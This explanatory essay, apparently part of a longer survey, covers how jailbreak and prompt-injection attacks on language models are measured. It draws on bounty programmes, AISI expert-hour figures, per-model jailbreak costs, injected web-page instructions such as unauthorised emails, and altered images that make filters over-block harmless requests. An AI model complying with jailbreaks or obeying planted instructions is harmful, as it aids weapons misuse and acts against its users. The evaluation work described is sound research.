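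The average is still the right figure for a developer who expects many misusers who each ask a different question and give up easily, because it predicts how many of them will succeed. It also works for comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions. When an attacker can keep drawing new requests, forecasts of the most dangerous request, such as those by Jones and colleagues, are more informative.

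### What a success rate counts

The success rates of two attacks are comparable only if both attacks get the same number of tries at each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison that gave a new attack method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one got a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, at least one of 392 tries will work 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

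They also tested how much repetition can achieve without any attack method. In an earlier study, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, had answered 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same questions 50 times each, with the model set to vary its replies widely, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the gap isn't exact. To benefit from the higher rate, someone has to keep asking the same question and recognise a good answer among 50 replies, and a novice may not be able to recognise one.

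Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, and a high success rate on requests like these doesn't indicate danger. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

The judge can distort a comparison too. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

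t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models. If t is 90% and f is 30% for the first model's replies, the attack will seem to fail 60% of the time. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the second, it will seem to fail 46% of the time. The judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, so its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors created the difference.

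### One method for a whole set of questions

Someone misusing a model for a project needs answers to many questions, and the success rate on single requests doesn't determine the chance of getting them all. Suppose attack methods succeed on 60% of questions on average, and a project has ten questions. If success on each question is independent, a method has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten answers. But if 60% of methods work on every question and the rest work on none, the average is the same, and a method picked at random has a 60% chance.

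In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic therefore tested for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. They argue that these matter most for novices, who can't check the answers and so need a method that works reliably. They had trained one classifier to screen users' inputs and another to screen the model's outputs. They gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

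About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail instead of half, no report contained answers to more than five. The system the participants attacked was too strict for ordinary use, because it would have refused about 44% of normal traffic.

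Results also varied widely between questions. Only four reports contained an answer to the most resistant question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. An attacker who needed only the easiest answer would have found the system far weaker than the headline result suggests. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, made a similar objection. He was disappointed that the goal was a single universal method, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

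A public test in February 2025 showed how much the number of failures depends on the definition of failure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports that 339 people got past the first of eight questions about chemical weapons but only four got past the last, the earliest on the sixth day. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal method and that another was a borderline case. The system therefore failed hundreds of times if any answer counts, four times if one person must get all eight answers, and once or twice if a single method must produce all eight.

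### Failures per thousand queries

Anthropic's later tests used a looser threshold, which produced enough failures to compare systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted a serious failure whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Their newer designs evaluate the model's reply together with the user's request, and the last two use a check that needs little compute to decide which conversations to examine more closely.

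| System | Queries by attackers | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The one serious failure of the final version took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours of attacks, and no method got all eight questions answered. But one failure is too few to rank this version reliably. Its true failure rate could be from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries, a range that includes the oldest system's 0.019. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards during the series.

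The stronger claim, that nobody found a universal method, depends on who searched. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, says they had found one in every system they had tested. Between two systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the longer time included developing a new method.

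The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can choose the easiest subject, so the relevant time is the shortest across subjects, not the average. In some cases AISI's testers needed no jailbreak, because the system answered the harmful request directly.

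Expert hours measure the effort needed to discover a method. Once someone has published it, others can use it in far less time until the developer blocks it. Automation can also reduce the effort of discovery. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Novices without a published method or automated tool would probably take much longer than AISI's experts.

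### The price of a reusable method

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave the cost in dollars. The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They assembled 1,000 attack methods at random from known components, and an expert put together another 500. They counted a method as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

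| Model | Universal methods among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $58 price applies to an attacker who doesn't mind which subject the method works on. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5. None of the expert's 500 methods worked on that model for biology requests. The attacker can also choose the model, so if all four are capable enough to help, the defenses of the best-defended one offer no protection.

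The judge's errors may partly explain the missing biology result. When Timm and colleagues checked its decisions against human labels, it had missed 33% of the real successes in biology. At that rate, a method that answered every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably misses fewer of the clear, detailed answers that a strong method produces, and ten methods did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But a method that truly worked on 80% of requests could easily have scored below the threshold.

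The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also weaker evidence than they look. If none of 1,000 random methods succeeds, the share of all methods that work could still be, at 95% confidence, about 0.3%. The components can form more than 100 million methods, so 300,000 of them could work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale.

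AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with 7,826 harmful requests and found that both resisted most attacks. The attacks that still succeeded were mainly adaptive, while fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. This doesn't contradict Timm and colleagues' result for Fable 5, because a model can resist every fixed method across a whole subject and still answer some individual requests when an attacker adjusts the wording to its replies.

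### Harder to measure than a norm ball

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking and defending language models is making less measurable progress than the older work on images, which was itself slow. Their main reason is that a language model's input has no natural limit. In the image setting, an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and gets the label "dog", has achieved nothing, so researchers required the altered image to stay within a norm ball around the original. A language model should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the user typed, so there is no original text that the attacker has to stay close to.

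Success is also hard to define. A wrong label is easy to check, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. When another language model acts as the judge, a defence built on a similar model can score almost perfectly by blocking whatever the judge would have counted as harmful. Some technical successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful sentence that the user supplied.

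These problems make the worst case hard to find. With images, automated attacks that adjust pixels in small steps soon outperformed people. Text consists of separate words, so it can't be adjusted that finely. In the studies that Rando and colleagues cite, human experts still found better attacks than automated searches did. Developers also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers often can't repeat a test.

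Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are harder to measure. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for this change in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on real systems are worth demonstrating, but think that scientific progress needs narrower problems with precise rules. Another reply is that language models may be easier to protect, because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs and doesn't need the right answer for every input. Rando and colleagues respond that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is difficult to define what a model must never output or to test that it never does.

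The best-supported reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues say this may be true on average but that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. AISI's later figures support both sides. Its experts broke every system, so none was secure in the worst case, but the increase in the time needed, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, is a large improvement against an attacker with limited time. FAR.AI's leaderboard partly addresses the complaint about comparisons by running the same attacks on every model. The list of attacks is fixed, much as image researchers fixed the norm ball, so a good score is limited in a similar way and covers only the attacks on the list.

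### When someone else writes the rest of the input

In prompt injection, the attacker might plant instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read while it works for someone else. The attacker can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the other documents, and may not know what they say, but can write almost anything in the page they control. Success is often easier to define than it is for harmful answers. Rando and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends an email without authorisation, which a test can check directly. Building a realistic test is harder, because the assistant needs working tools and a believable set of tasks.

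An attacker who wants one person's assistant to misbehave needs the attack to work with whatever that person asks it to do. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page can wait for any one of thousands of visitors to make a request that lets the attack work. A success rate averaged over tasks estimates the first attacker's chances if the victim's task is typical, but it greatly understates the second attacker's chances.

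Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied a case in which the image is given and the accompanying text is unknown. Their attacker wants safety filters to block harmless requests so that users lose patience with a service. The attacker slightly alters ordinary pictures and posts them online. Someone later downloads one and uploads it to an AI service with their own request, such as to edit the picture. The attack succeeds if the service's filter, which checks the picture and text together, blocks them.

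A single alteration therefore has to work with many different texts, much like a universal perturbation, except that the image stays the same and the text varies. Shi and colleagues started from random everyday photographs that the filter classified as safe and tested four filters with full knowledge of each. In one test on Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, they allowed L∞ changes of up to 16/255. An older method succeeded 96.5% of the time with the texts used to prepare the attack, but only 68.7% of the time with new, realistic requests. Their method, which relied more on the picture and less on particular wordings, achieved 98.9% and 82.8%. Not knowing the text therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by about 28 percentage points with the older method and 16 with the new one.

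The experiment used random pictures, but a real attacker could test many, as with NeuralHash, and keep the ones that the filter blocks with almost any text. The limit on visible changes may also be stricter than necessary, because users never see the original and will notice a change only if the picture looks odd.

The average success rate is the right figure for this attacker, because the attack disrupts a service only if the filter blocks a large share of the requests that include the altered pictures. The attacker also has to know which filter the service uses. When Shi and colleagues tried pictures made for one filter on the other three, the success rate never exceeded 3.7%.
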